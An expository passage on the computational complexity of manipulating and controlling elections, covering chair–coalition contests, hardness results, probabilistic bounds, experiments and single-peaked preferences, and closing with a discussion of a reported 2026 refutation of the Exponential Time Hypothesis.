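For any voting rule with a fast method of counting votes, these chains give an upper bound on the difficulty of each combined problem. When the coalition helps the chair, the two "there is" choices combine into one, so the problem is in NP. When the coalition opposes the chair, the question has the form "there is, for all" if the chair moves first and "for all, there is" if the coalition moves first. Both forms are on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A proposed control action is then no longer enough to check success quickly, because one must also rule out every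 possible reply by the coalition that would defeat it.

A two-round election can add another switch between "for all" and "there is" if the manipulators may vote again between rounds. Suppose the coalition casts its first-round ballots, the chair splits the voters into two committees, and the coalition then casts new ballots in the final. The chain is "for all, there is, for all", which puts the bound on the third level if tied first-round winners advance. If tied winners are eliminated, at most two candidates reach the final, so a coalition of j voters has only j + 1 ways to divide its votes. An algorithm can check them all, which removes the last "for all" and lowers the bound to the second level. When the chair moves first, the coalition's two moves are consecutive and count as a single "for all", so the bound stays on the second level under either tie rule.

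Fitzsimmons and colleagues constructed voting rules that reach these bounds. In one, the chair adds candidates and the only voter is a manipulator. The name of candidate p encodes a logical formula. The chair sets half of its variables by adding one of two possible candidates for each, one standing for true and the other for false. The voter sets the remaining variables by ranking each added candidate above or below p. Every candidate wins if the formula is true, and none wins otherwise.

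Suppose the chair sets a variable x, and then the voter sees x and sets a variable y. If the formula requires x to equal y, the chair always fails, because the voter can choose the opposite value. If the formula requires only that x or y be true, the chair succeeds by making x true. In general, the chair's problem is to decide whether some setting of the chair's variables makes the formula true for every setting of the voter's variables, which is the standard example of a hardest problem on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

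The third-level construction was more difficult because the coalition's first-round ballots have to affect the final, but the coalition has replaced them by then. They can therefore affect the final only through the set of finalists.

### Deleting the opposition

When the chair moves first, deleting voters is easier than the general bound suggests, because the chair can delete manipulators. Suppose a plan deletes a sincere voter, Sam, keeps a manipulator, Max, and works however the manipulators vote. It must then work even if Max casts the ballot Sam would have cast. Deleting Max instead of Sam gives the same list of ballots as in that case, so that plan works too.

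The chair can therefore delete manipulators before anyone else. If some manipulators remain, it only remains to check whether p wins for all their possible ballots, which is a coNP question. If none remain, the question is whether there are sincere voters whose deletion makes p win, which is an NP question. The chair succeeds if the answer is yes for any permitted number of deletions. Each number has to be checked because deleting more manipulators can hurt the chair under some rules. Fitzsimmons and colleagues mention a rule under which everybody wins if there are four voters and nobody wins if there are fewer.

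No switch between "there is" and "for all" remains. The problem belongs to coDP, the class of problems that combine an NP question and a coNP question with "or". Fitzsimmons and colleagues acknowledge in a later version of the paper that early versions wrongly classified it as one of the hardest problems on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

### Which hardness results carry over

Ordinary control is the special case of each combined problem in which there are no manipulators. So if control alone is NP-hard, each combined problem is too, whether the manipulators help or oppose the chair and whoever moves first.

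For control by adding or deleting, manipulation alone is also a special case, in which the chair's limit is 0. If the coalition helps the chair, this case is the ordinary manipulation problem, so any hardness result for manipulation applies directly to the combined problem.

Suppose the coalition opposes the chair, so that the coalition wants to elect p and the chair wants to stop p but may not delete anybody. The chair then succeeds exactly when the coalition cannot elect p. So if it is NP-hard to tell whether manipulators can elect a candidate, it is coNP-hard to tell whether a chair can stop that candidate against their opposition. Similarly, if it is NP-hard to tell whether manipulators can stop a candidate, it is coNP-hard to tell whether a chair can elect that candidate against their opposition.

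Partition is an exception because it has no limit to set to 0. The chair may leave one part empty, but the input cannot force this, and another split might succeed where the coalition's ballots alone would fail. A proof that manipulation is hard therefore does not automatically show that combining manipulation with partition is hard.

### Three rules that stay easy

Plurality, Condorcet and approval voting are easy to manipulate, so any hardness the combined problem inherits must come from control. Where control alone is NP-complete, every combined version is at least NP-hard. Fitzsimmons and colleagues proved that where control alone is in P, the combined versions are also in P, provided the manipulators cannot vote again between rounds. This holds whether the manipulators help or oppose the chair, and regardless of who moves first.

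| Rule | Control that stays polynomial with manipulators present |
|---|---|
| Plurality | Adding or deleting voters; splitting voters if ties eliminate |
| Condorcet and approval | Adding, deleting or splitting candidates; adding, deleting or splitting voters to stop a candidate |

In most of these cases, the coalition has a best ballot that doesn't depend on the chair's action. Manipulators who want to elect p vote for p. To stop p, they vote for the same highest-scoring rival under plurality, rank p last under Condorcet voting, or approve everyone except p under approval voting. An algorithm can fill in those ballots and then run the ordinary control algorithm.

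Manipulators helping the chair elect a candidate p sometimes have to do more than rank p first. Under Condorcet voting, suppose three sincere voters rank r > s > p and two rank s > r > p, while the chair and one manipulator want p to win. The chair puts r and s in one first-round group and p alone in the other. If the manipulator votes p > r > s, then r beats s by 4 to 2, reaches the final and beats p by 5 to 1. If the manipulator votes p > s > r, then r and s tie, nobody wins their group, and p wins the final unopposed, although five of the six voters rank p last. Fitzsimmons and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for finding such ballots with any number of rivals. Depending on the election, the ballots create a tie or a cycle among the rivals in the first-round group.

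### Should an ally always vote for p?

A chair who splits the voters under plurality, with tied winners eliminated, might tell all the allied manipulators to vote for p. Fitzsimmons and colleagues give a split where this is a mistake. The first committee contains one voter, who ranks p > a > b. The second contains 100 voters who rank a > b > p, 101 who rank b > a > p, and one manipulator.

If the manipulator votes for p, the second committee nominates b, who easily beats p in the final. If the manipulator votes for a, then a and b tie at 101 votes, the second committee nominates nobody, and p wins.

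But the chair could get the same result with a different split. If the manipulator votes for p and the chair moves the manipulator and one of the b-voters to the first committee, p wins that committee by 2 votes to 1. The second committee is then tied, with 100 votes each for a and b, so it still nominates nobody.

The same exchange works in general. Take any split and any coalition ballots that make p win, and let the first committee be one that p wins alone. Manipulators there can switch to p without doing any harm. As long as the second committee contains a manipulator who votes for some other candidate a, the chair can do the following:

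1. Change that manipulator's vote to p and move the manipulator to the first committee.
2. For every candidate other than a who still has a supporter in the second committee, move one such supporter to the first committee. If that supporter is a manipulator, change the vote to p.

Each round gives p at least one more vote in the first committee and gives each rival at most one, so p is still the only winner there. In the second committee, every candidate with any votes loses exactly one, so the leaders stay the same until the committee is empty. If the second committee nominates a rival c at the end, it also nominated c at the start, when c did not beat p in the final. The only ballots that changed now rank p first, so c still cannot beat p.

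If some combination of split and ballots makes p win, then some split makes p win when every manipulator votes for p. The chair can therefore assume those ballots and run the ordinary algorithm for splitting voters. The advice to vote for p is right as long as the chair chooses the split to suit those ballots.

The chair's opponents also have a standard plan: the coalition votes for the highest-scoring rival who could beat p head to head with its support. Fitzsimmons and colleagues show that if p wins against this plan under some split, then there is a split under which p wins whatever the coalition does, so the chair gains nothing by moving second in this form of control.

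### Weighted votes: veto and Borda

With three candidates and weighted voters, a hostile coalition can make the chair's problem easier or harder than a friendly one does. The results for a chair who adds voters to elect p are:

| | Veto | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulators | P | NP-complete |
| Coalition helps the chair | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Coalition opposes, chair moves first | P | NP-complete |
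| Coalition opposes and moves first | P | NP-hard and coNP-hard |

Under veto, allies have to divide their vetoes between p's two rivals, which is the Partition problem from the previous section. Opponents all veto p, so the chair can fill in their ballots and then add the heaviest useful voters, as in an election without manipulators. The same results hold for deleting voters.

Under Borda, a chair who moves first needs to check only that p survives when the manipulators all vote a > b > p and when they all vote b > a > p. Manipulators who oppose p should always rank p last, and if any set of their ballots lets a rival overtake p, so does the set in which they all rank that rival first. The two checks replace the "for all" choice over the coalition's ballots, which keeps the problem in NP.

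A coalition that moves first must choose one set of ballots to meet several possible replies from the chair. Fitzsimmons and colleagues use this in another reduction from Partition. The Partition numbers, which add up to 2K, become the weights of the manipulators, who are the only registered voters. The chair may add one of two unregistered voters, each of weight 3K − 1. One ranks p > a > b and the other p > b > a.

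| | Weights 3, 5, 6 and 8 | Weights 3, 5, 6 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| K | 11 | 12 |
| Weight of each voter in the pool | 32 | 35 |
| Manipulators who vote a > b > p | 3 and 8 | 3 and 10 |
| Manipulators who vote b > a > p | 5 and 6 | 5 and 6 |
| Points before the chair moves | p 0, a 33, b 33 | p 0, a 37, b 35 |
| Chair adds | p > a > b | p > b > a |
| Final points | p 64, a 65, b 33 | p 70, a 37, b 70 |
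| Result | a wins | p ties for first |

Adding a voter lets p gain 3K − 1 points on the rival that voter ranks second, and twice as many on the rival ranked last. If the manipulators can split their weight equally, both rivals have 3K points and p has none, so p stays one point behind whichever rival the added voter ranks second.

If no equal split exists, the chair always succeeds. The manipulators have 6K points to distribute, so a and b can both reach 3K only through an equal split. Without one, either a or b has at most 3K − 1 points, and the chair adds the voter who ranks that rival second. The other rival has at most 4K points, which p can also match because 2(3K − 1) ≥ 4K for any positive whole number K.

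So the chair can succeed exactly when the Partition instance has no solution, which makes the chair's problem coNP-hard. It therefore cannot be in NP unless NP equals coNP, although control and manipulation are each in NP on their own. The chair's problem is also NP-hard, because control by adding voters is NP-complete under Borda even without manipulators.

The outcome of the second election in the table depends on the order of moves. If the chair had to add the p > b > a voter first, all the manipulators could vote b > a > p, and b would beat p by 83 points to 70. Adding the other voter instead would let candidate a win by the same score.

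Fitzsimmons and colleagues leave open exactly where the Borda problem lies between these lower bounds and the second level. If the chair deletes voters after the coalition has voted, they show only that the problem is NP-hard. They also leave open how hard the contest between chair and coalition is under rules such as Copeland, Llull and Schulze. Inheritance gives part of the answer for Schulze. Control by adding or deleting voters is NP-complete without manipulators, remains NP-complete with an allied coalition, and is at least NP-hard against an opposing one. All the rules that Fitzsimmons and colleagues prove reach the second or third level are artificial, and they ask whether any real-world rule does so.

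### One chair with several kinds of control

Before anyone combined control with manipulation, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra studied a chair who uses several attacks at once, such as scaring off a competitor while encouraging supporters to vote, in *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (2010). Their chair may add and delete candidates, add and delete voters, and bribe voters, with a separate limit for each. A fast algorithm for separate limits also works when the chair has one overall budget, because it can be run on every way of dividing that budget among the attacks.

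Under plurality, control remains computationally easy when the chair can combine adding, deleting and bribing voters. Suppose w has 40 votes, x has 35 and p has 33, as in an earlier example, and the chair may add, delete and bribe two voters each. The chair adds two p-voters, deletes two w-voters, and bribes two more w-voters to vote for p, so p wins with 37 votes to 36 for w and 35 for x. This takes six actions, compared with 8 using only additions or 11 using only deletions, because each bribe both adds a vote to p and takes one from w.

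A rule that resists any one of the chair's attacks also resists a combination that includes it, since the limits on the other attacks might be 0. Faliszewski and colleagues show that if a rule is immune to one attack and vulnerable to another, the chair can usually ignore the first. Partition is an exception. Suppose p has 50 approvals and c has 100, and the chair can add a newcomer who also has 100. Approval voting is immune to attempts to elect p by adding candidates, and dividing p and c into first-round groups does not help p either. But if the chair adds the newcomer and puts both rivals in one first-round group, they tie and drop out, and p wins.

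Attacks that are easy separately can also be hard together. Faliszewski and colleagues formalise Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century proposal that members of a religious community elect a leader from among themselves. Under their rule, nobody wins unless the voters and the candidates are the same people. A chair who may add only candidates, or only voters, has no real choice, because only one set of additions can make the two lists match. A chair who may add both can choose which voters to bring in and then add candidates to match, and deciding whether this can make p win is NP-hard.

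### Longer contests

*A Parameterized Perspective on Protecting Elections* (2019) studies a contest in which both sides act on the electorate and nobody casts a false ballot. A defender first protects some groups of voters, and an attacker then tries to change the result by attacking a limited number of groups. The defender must find a choice that works against every possible attack, just as a chair who moves first must find an action that works against every possible manipulation.

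Koutecký and Talmon (2020), in *Multi-Party Campaigning*, consider several bribers who take turns rewriting ballots within a budget, so the chain of moves grows with the number of rounds. They express whether a briber has a winning strategy as a logical formula about whole numbers, and show that an algorithm can find the best strategy efficiently when there are few candidates, because it only needs to track how many voters hold each ranking.

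Voters in a party primary choose who reaches the general election, somewhat like a chair who controls which candidates run. Cleveland, de Keijzer and Polukarov (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Primary Elections*, study plurality primaries followed by a general election. Finding one voter's best strategy is NP-complete if there are many parties and the voter can take part in every primary. In their proof, each party has two politicians, who represent the two values of a logical variable, and a single voter picks all the nominees, much as a chair picks new candidates to add.

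Deciding whether there is a set of strategies from which no voter would want to deviate is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. When the parties vote one after another, the corresponding question is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The number of switches between "there is" and "for all" in these problems can grow with the size of the election.

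Under some rules, control reaches the second level of the polynomial hierarchy even without an opponent. The Kemeny rule finds the ranking that disagrees with the ballots on the fewest pairs of candidates, and elects the candidate at the top. A chair who wants to elect p must find an action and a ranking headed by p such that no other ranking fits the resulting ballots better. According to *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021), control problems under this rule tend to be complete for the second level. The bounds of Fitzsimmons and colleagues do not cover the Kemeny rule, because they assume that the winner can be found quickly. *Very Hard Electoral Control Problems* (2018) lists manipulation under rules whose winners are hard to compute as future work.

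## How far hardness protects an election

Bartholdi and colleagues hoped that resistance (NP-hardness) would protect real elections. In their paper on control, they suggested that some rules might resist even "a chairman armed with a large computer and perfect information". They argued that a chair who faces an NP-complete problem has no set procedure to follow and must search through exponentially many possibilities. Later authors call this protection a complexity shield.

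Bartholdi and colleagues also conceded that NP-hardness covers only the worst case in large enough elections, and left computational tests to determine how large. They noted that any problem with a fixed maximum size is technically easy, since trying every possibility takes a bounded amount of work. But a chair working with pencil and paper may fail to control even a small committee.

Cryptographers trusted NP-complete problems enough to base ciphers on them, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that NP-hardness protects elections. The designer of a cipher needs nearly every key to be hard to break, and can achieve that by choosing keys at random. NP-hardness implies only that some elections are hard to attack, and nobody chooses voters' preferences to make an attack difficult.

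An attacker may also get around a hard problem by using slightly more resources than the minimum needed. Under Borda, for instance, one manipulator beyond the minimum makes successful ballots easy to find.

Hardness leaves a different gap in weighted elections. Manipulating a three-candidate veto election amounts to solving the Partition problem, which is hard only when the weights are very large. If 1,000 shareholders hold a million votes between them, a program can go through the shareholders one by one, keeping a table of every total that some group of them can reach. This takes about a billion simple steps, which a computer can do in seconds.

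### How often a false ballot helps

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't show how often a voter can gain by casting a false ballot. If such opportunities were extremely rare, voters would have little to gain from looking for them. Friedgut, Kalai, Keller and Nisan therefore asked how likely it is that some voter in a random election has a reason to lie, and answered the question for three candidates in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011).

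In their model, each voter independently picks one of the possible rankings, all equally likely, an assumption social choice theorists call impartial culture. The theorem also has to allow for rules that are almost dictatorships, because a rule that follows one voter's wishes in all but a millionth of elections very rarely rewards lying. It therefore includes a distance, ε, the share of all possible elections in which the outcome would have to change to turn the rule into one of the exceptions to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

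Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved a similar result for four or more candidates, but only for neutral rules, which treat all candidates alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that restriction. With n voters and k candidates, the chance that some voter can gain by lying is at least:

| Result | Candidates | Rules | Lower bound |
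|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut, Kalai, Keller and Nisan | 3 | All | a constant × ε⁶ / n |
| Isaksson and colleagues | 4 or more | Neutral | ε² / (10⁴ n³ k³⁰) |
| Mossel and Rácz | 3 or more | All | ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶) |

The three papers define the exceptional rules, and so ε, slightly differently.

With 100 voters and four candidates, the last bound is less than one in 10²⁷². Mossel and Rácz wanted to show that the chance falls no faster than a power of n and k, and did not try to make the bound sharp. For hardness to hide nearly every opportunity, the chance would have to fall exponentially.

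Their proof also narrows the search for a false ballot that helps the voter. The same lower bound holds if the voter may only rearrange four neighbouring candidates on the honest ballot. With 20 candidates, there are 17 such blocks of four and 24 ways to order each, so a voter has at most 408 ballots to test instead of 2.4 billion billion. This applies even to rules such as STV, where finding a helpful false ballot is NP-complete in the worst case. Mossel and Rácz point out that the result has no bearing on computation when there are three candidates, because a voter can try all six rankings.

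The theorems guarantee that a simple search succeeds in some elections, but they leave open how hard the remaining ones are, so they do not show that manipulation is usually easy. Real voters also don't choose rankings at random. Isaksson and colleagues conclude only that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely".

### How many votes it takes

These theorems cover false ballots by a single voter. Xia (2012), in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?*, puts coalitions and a chair who adds or deletes voters into one framework. Each attack consists of operations that change the list of ballots:

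| Attack | One operation |
|---|---|
| Manipulation by a coalition | Add a ballot with any ranking |
| Adding voters | Add a ballot with a ranking found in the pool |
| Deleting voters | Remove one of the existing ballots |
| Bribery | Replace an existing ballot with any other |

Xia asks how many operations the attacker needs when n voters draw their ballots independently from the same distribution, the number of candidates is fixed and n becomes very large. With probability as close to 1 as one likes, the answer falls into one of four cases:

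| Operations needed | Typical situation |
|---|---|
| None | The attacker's goal is already met |
| A multiple of √n | The candidates who matter are equally popular on average |
| A multiple of n | One candidate is more popular by a fixed share of the vote |
| No number is enough | The chair has no useful voters to add or delete |

Majority voting between two candidates, a and b, shows where √n comes from. If each voter is equally likely to support either candidate, the winner's lead is usually about √n, or 100 votes among 10,000 voters and 1,000 among a million. If each voter instead has a 51 percent chance of supporting a, a's expected lead is 2 percent of n, or 200 votes among 10,000 voters and 20,000 among a million. With 100 times as many voters, b therefore needs about 10 times as many manipulators in an even race, but 100 times as many in an uneven one.

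For other rules, Xia writes the attack as a set of linear inequalities. The unknowns are how many operations of each kind the attack uses, and the inequalities require it to close certain gaps in the vote totals. With a fixed number of candidates, the smallest whole-number solution grows at most in proportion to the largest gap. In a random election, each gap is of order √n or n, so the number of operations is too. The argument covers all scoring rules, approval voting, STV, Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs.

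A chair who needs to add voters in a close race, and can find useful ones, therefore needs a number of the same order as a coalition does. The multiple may differ, because the chair can add only ballots from the pool. Under the common rules, a coalition can always succeed if it is large enough to outvote everyone else, but a chair who adds or deletes voters may have no way to succeed, and Xia could not determine how often this happens. The framework does not cover adding, deleting or partitioning candidates, or partitioning voters, because these attacks do more than change the list of ballots.

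Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, estimates the chance that a coalition of at most B voters can manipulate a random election with n voters. For many common rules it is of order B/√n, until that reaches 1. In an electorate of a million, each extra manipulator adds about a thousandth to the chance of success, multiplied by a constant that depends on the rule. For a single manipulator under STV or a scoring rule such as Borda, the chance is of order 1/√n. Earlier work had established that order only as an upper bound, with a lower bound of order 1/n⁶⁷ from theorems like Mossel and Rácz's. Xia extends many of these results to adding and deleting voters and to bribery.

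The 2022 paper also relaxes the assumption that voters rank candidates at random. A hypothetical adversary can choose a different distribution for each voter from a given set, and the formula stays the same for a large class of such sets. If the adversary can also rewrite a fixed percentage of the ballots afterwards, the chance of success no longer shrinks as the electorate grows.

Xia concluded in 2012 that complexity might be only a weak barrier, since an attacker can estimate how many votes it needs without computing anything. A small coalition in a large, uneven race can expect to fail, and a large coalition in an even race can expect to succeed. The hard cases would have to lie between these, where the coalition's size is near √n. But Xia's theorem assumes a fixed number of candidates, and the unweighted problems are easy in that setting anyway. It therefore provides little evidence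 about elections with many candidates, where NP-hardness does apply.

Fast answers also help election auditors, who can use the smallest number of ballots that could have changed the result to decide how many paper ballots to check.

### What a search finds in ten minutes

Computational tests can include elections with many candidates. Rothe and Schend (2012), in *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting*, ran what they describe as the first experiments on NP-hard control problems. Under the Bucklin rule, a candidate's score is the smallest number i such that a majority of voters rank that candidate in their top i places. The lowest score wins, and ties go to the candidate with the larger majority. Fallback voting works the same way, except that voters rank only the candidates they approve of, and if nobody reaches a majority, the candidate with the most approvals wins.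 Fallback voting is resistant to 20 of the 22 standard types of control.

Rothe and Schend generated elections with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 candidates and the same choice of numbers of voters, which makes 36 sizes. For each size, they tested 500 elections per rule, type of control and ballot model, or about 1.8 million in all. They used two models:

- **Impartial culture:** every ballot is equally likely.
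- **Two mainstreams:** the computer draws two ballots at random to represent two currents in society. Each voter casts the first with probability 1/3, the second with probability 1/3, and otherwise another ballot.

The program first rules out some hopeless cases, such as when every voter ranks the chair's candidate last. It then sorts the voters or candidates by how useful they seem and searches through groups of them, starting with the most promising. It stops after ten minutes on an ordinary desktop computer. The table shows the range of success rates across the 36 sizes and the share of all searches that ran out of time.

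| Rule and attack | Success, impartial culture | Success, two mainstreams | Out of time (impartial culture, two mainstreams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucklin, adding voters to elect someone | 2–99% | 1–41% | 11%, 6% |
| Bucklin, adding candidates to elect someone | 0–23% | 0–11% | 50%, 49% |
| Bucklin, adding candidates to stop someone | 71–99% | 42–77% | 6%, 12% |
| Fallback, adding voters to elect someone | 4–99% | 1–41% | 13%, 13% |
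| Fallback, adding candidates to elect someone | 1–11% | 0–7% | 51%, 50% |
| Plurality, adding candidates to elect someone | 0–20% | 0–3% | 50%, 34% |
| Plurality, adding candidates to stop someone | 70–99% | 47–60% | 7%, 25% |
| Plurality, splitting voters to elect someone, ties promote | 0–54% | 0–13% | 24%, 23% |

Rothe and Schend conclude that a chair can often solve NP-hard control problems in practice. Stopping a candidate from winning was much easier than electing one, although both problems are NP-hard in most of the cases they tested. Control was also easier under impartial culture in nearly every case, probably because random ballots leave candidates about equally popular, so a small change can decide the result.

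The averages don't show how sharply the results depended on the size of the election. When the chair added candidates under fallback voting with random ballots, no search ran out of time with 8 candidates, even with 128 voters. With 32 candidates and 128 voters, 483 of 500 searches ran out of time. The program solved the problem reliably only when there were few groups of new candidates to try. The timeouts don't prove that the larger elections were hard, since a better algorithm might have solved them.

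In those elections with 8 candidates, the chair could succeed in only 16 to 35 of 500 cases. This form of control fails mostly because no choice of newcomers would work. A newcomer can never move the chair's candidate up anyone's ranking, and helps only by taking support from stronger rivals. Rothe and Schend suspect that most of the unfinished searches had no solution either. A rule can therefore be safe from a type of control in most elections for reasons unrelated to NP-hardness.

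Walsh had already tested manipulation of veto in 2009 and STV in 2010, and later worked with Davies and others on Borda. Rothe and Schend report that these rules, too, could be manipulated effectively in many cases despite their NP-hardness. In the experiments on both manipulation and control, the share of successful attacks changed gradually, whereas computer scientists expect an abrupt change in really hard problems. Random logical formulas, for example, go suddenly from almost always having a solution to almost never having one as the number of clauses grows, and the hardest formulas lie near the jump. Xia reports the same gradual change for coalitions of size near √n under STV and veto.

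Rothe and Schend tested only artificial elections, and success rates differed widely even between their two models for generating ballots. The chair could control up to 99 percent of Bucklin elections by adding voters when ballots were random, but at most 41 percent when ballots came from the model with two mainstreams.

### Candidates on a line

Real preferences often have more structure than random ones, and hardness proofs may need combinations of ballots that this structure rules out. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed on a single line so that each voter's liking falls off in both directions from a favourite, as in the earlier tax-rate example. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe showed in *The Shield That Never Was* (2011) that many NP-hard manipulation and control problems can be solved in polynomial time when preferences are single-peaked.

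Weighted manipulation under veto with three candidates is a simple case. When the three candidates are on a line, nobody ranks the middle one last. If p is in the middle, nobody vetoes p, so p always at least ties for first. If p is at one end, nobody vetoes the middle candidate, so p can tie for first only if nobody vetoes p either. The manipulators can therefore all cast the same ballot, with p on top, and don't have to work out how to divide their weights.

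Control by adding voters under approval voting is NP-complete in general, because a ballot may approve any set of p's rivals. On a line, each voter approves a stretch of neighbouring candidates. Suppose the candidates stand in the order a, b, p, c, d. The current totals are 12, 11, 10, 11 and 12, a tie for first is enough for p, and the pool contains four voters:

| Voter in the pool | Approves |
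|---|---|
| First | a, b, p |
| Second | b, p |
| Third | p, c |
| Fourth | p, c, d |

Every added voter gives p a point, so p gains on a rival only when an added ballot omits that rival. Candidate c leads p by one point and d leads by two, so at least one added ballot must omit c and at least two must omit d. The chair goes through the rivals to the right of p, nearest first, and when several ballots would work, adds the one that reaches least far to the left. For c, the chair chooses the second voter over the first. For d, the chair needs one more ballot and chooses the third voter, who approves nobody to the left of p. Both added ballots omit a and one omits b, which is enough for p to catch them too. All five candidates finish on 12. If the chair had picked the first voter instead of the second, a would have won with 13.

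If the left side still needed ballots, the chair would add them in the same way. The method works because a ballot that approves p and omits c must also omit d. Each rival's requirement includes those of the rivals nearer to p on the same side, so the chair never has to undo a choice.

Some manipulation problems stay hard even when preferences are single-peaked. In one example, candidates a, p and b stand on a line in that order, and the rule gives 3 points for first place, 1 for second and none for last. Sincere voters with a total weight of 55 rank a > p > b, and sincere voters with the same total weight rank b > p > a, so a and b have 165 points each and p has 110. Manipulators with weights 3, 5, 6 and 8 all rank p first, which brings p to 176. They must rank a or b second, and each rival can take only 11 more points without passing p, so the manipulators have to split their weight equally.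 This is the Partition problem again, even though every ballot is single-peaked. The difficulty doesn't arise under Borda. If no sincere voter ranks p last, at most one rival can be ahead of p, and all the manipulators can rank the rival who is not ahead second.

Few real electorates are perfectly single-peaked. *The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2011) studies electorates with a few exceptions, called mavericks. One maverick can be enough to bring back NP-hardness. In the reduction from Partition to veto, the only sincere voter vetoes p, and each manipulator vetoes a or b. If the line runs a, p, b, the manipulators' ballots are all single-peaked, and the sincere voter is the only maverick.

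Other problems remain easy to solve with several mavericks. In the approval example, mavericks among the registered voters only change the starting totals, and the method works for any starting totals. If the pool contains ten mavericks, the chair can try all 1,024 ways of including or excluding them and run the same method on the rest of the pool each time. The running time stays polynomial as long as the number of mavericks grows no faster than the logarithm of the size of the election.

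The difference comes from what the mavericks can do. In the approval election, they give the chair a few more options to try. In the veto election, p stands between the two rivals, so no single-peaked ballot can veto p. One heavy maverick does veto p, which puts p behind both rivals and leaves all the manipulators with a difficult choice.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Bartholdi and colleagues also wrote that NP-completeness apparently implies that any method must take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. This doesn't follow even if P and NP differ. An NP-complete problem might take, say, 2^√n steps, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2^n. For n = 10,000, these are 2^100 and 2^10,000 steps.

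In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi stated the stronger belief as an explicit assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem with three-part clauses used in the hardness proof for the chess tie-break. Under the hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables.

The hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm, found by one of its models, whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, together with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, also found by an AI model. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The exponent is roughly n × log log n / √(log n), so the saving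 over exhaustive search grows with n, but extremely slowly.

Researchers have used the hypothesis to derive lower bounds for many other problems, and reductions extend these bounds to voting. One of Fortnow's examples is the clique problem, which asks for a group of k points in a network that are all joined to one another. Under the hypothesis, this takes time exponential in the number of points. A group is a clique exactly when the points outside it include at least one point from every unjoined pair, so finding a clique is a hitting set problem with one element for each point. The reduction by Bartholdi and colleagues turns this problem into a plurality election with one possible newcomer for each element. Under the hypothesis, a chair choosing among m possible newcomers would therefore need time exponential in m in the worst case, and no method could improve on trying all 2^m groups by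 more than a constant factor in the exponent.

The premise of that argument no longer holds. Fortnow stresses that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true, so the chair's problem might still take exponential time, but proving it would need another argument.

The refutation has a subtler effect on plurality elections with few voters, where adding candidates is W[1]-hard. That result rests on the assumption that no algorithm can find cliques of size k in a running time whose exponent doesn't grow with k. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied this assumption, so the refutation removes one of the main reasons to believe it but does not disprove it.

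The new algorithm doesn't affect many other voting problems, because it helps only when translating a problem into 3-SAT doesn't increase the number of variables too much. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for Subset Sum, the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given target, where the best algorithms still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps. Partition, the special case in which the target is half the total, underlies the hardness of weighted manipulation under veto and of weighted control under Borda. This running time was never much protection against small groups. It is about a million steps with 40 weighted manipulators and about 10¹⁵ with 100.

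The new algorithm also has no practical use for an attacker. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the details of OpenAI's paper that the version with the best bound does nothing but exhaustive search unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹'⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Physicists estimate that the observable universe has around 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

Existing software is a more realistic threat to the protection that hardness offers. Control by adding voters or candidates is in NP, so a chair can translate the problem into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that uses each failed attempt to rule out others and often solves large formulas quickly. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will beat these solvers in practice. He also writes that, apart from breaking codes, we are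 running out of real-world problems that would still need P = NP. If he is right, the difficulty of breaking codes is a poor guide to how well NP-hardness protects elections.

Whether P equals NP remains open. The refutation doesn't affect NP-hardness, which depends only on reductions, so every rule that was resistant to an attack before October 2026 still is. But even if P and NP differ, that alone doesn't determine how much longer than polynomial time the attacker needs, or how many elections require that extra time.
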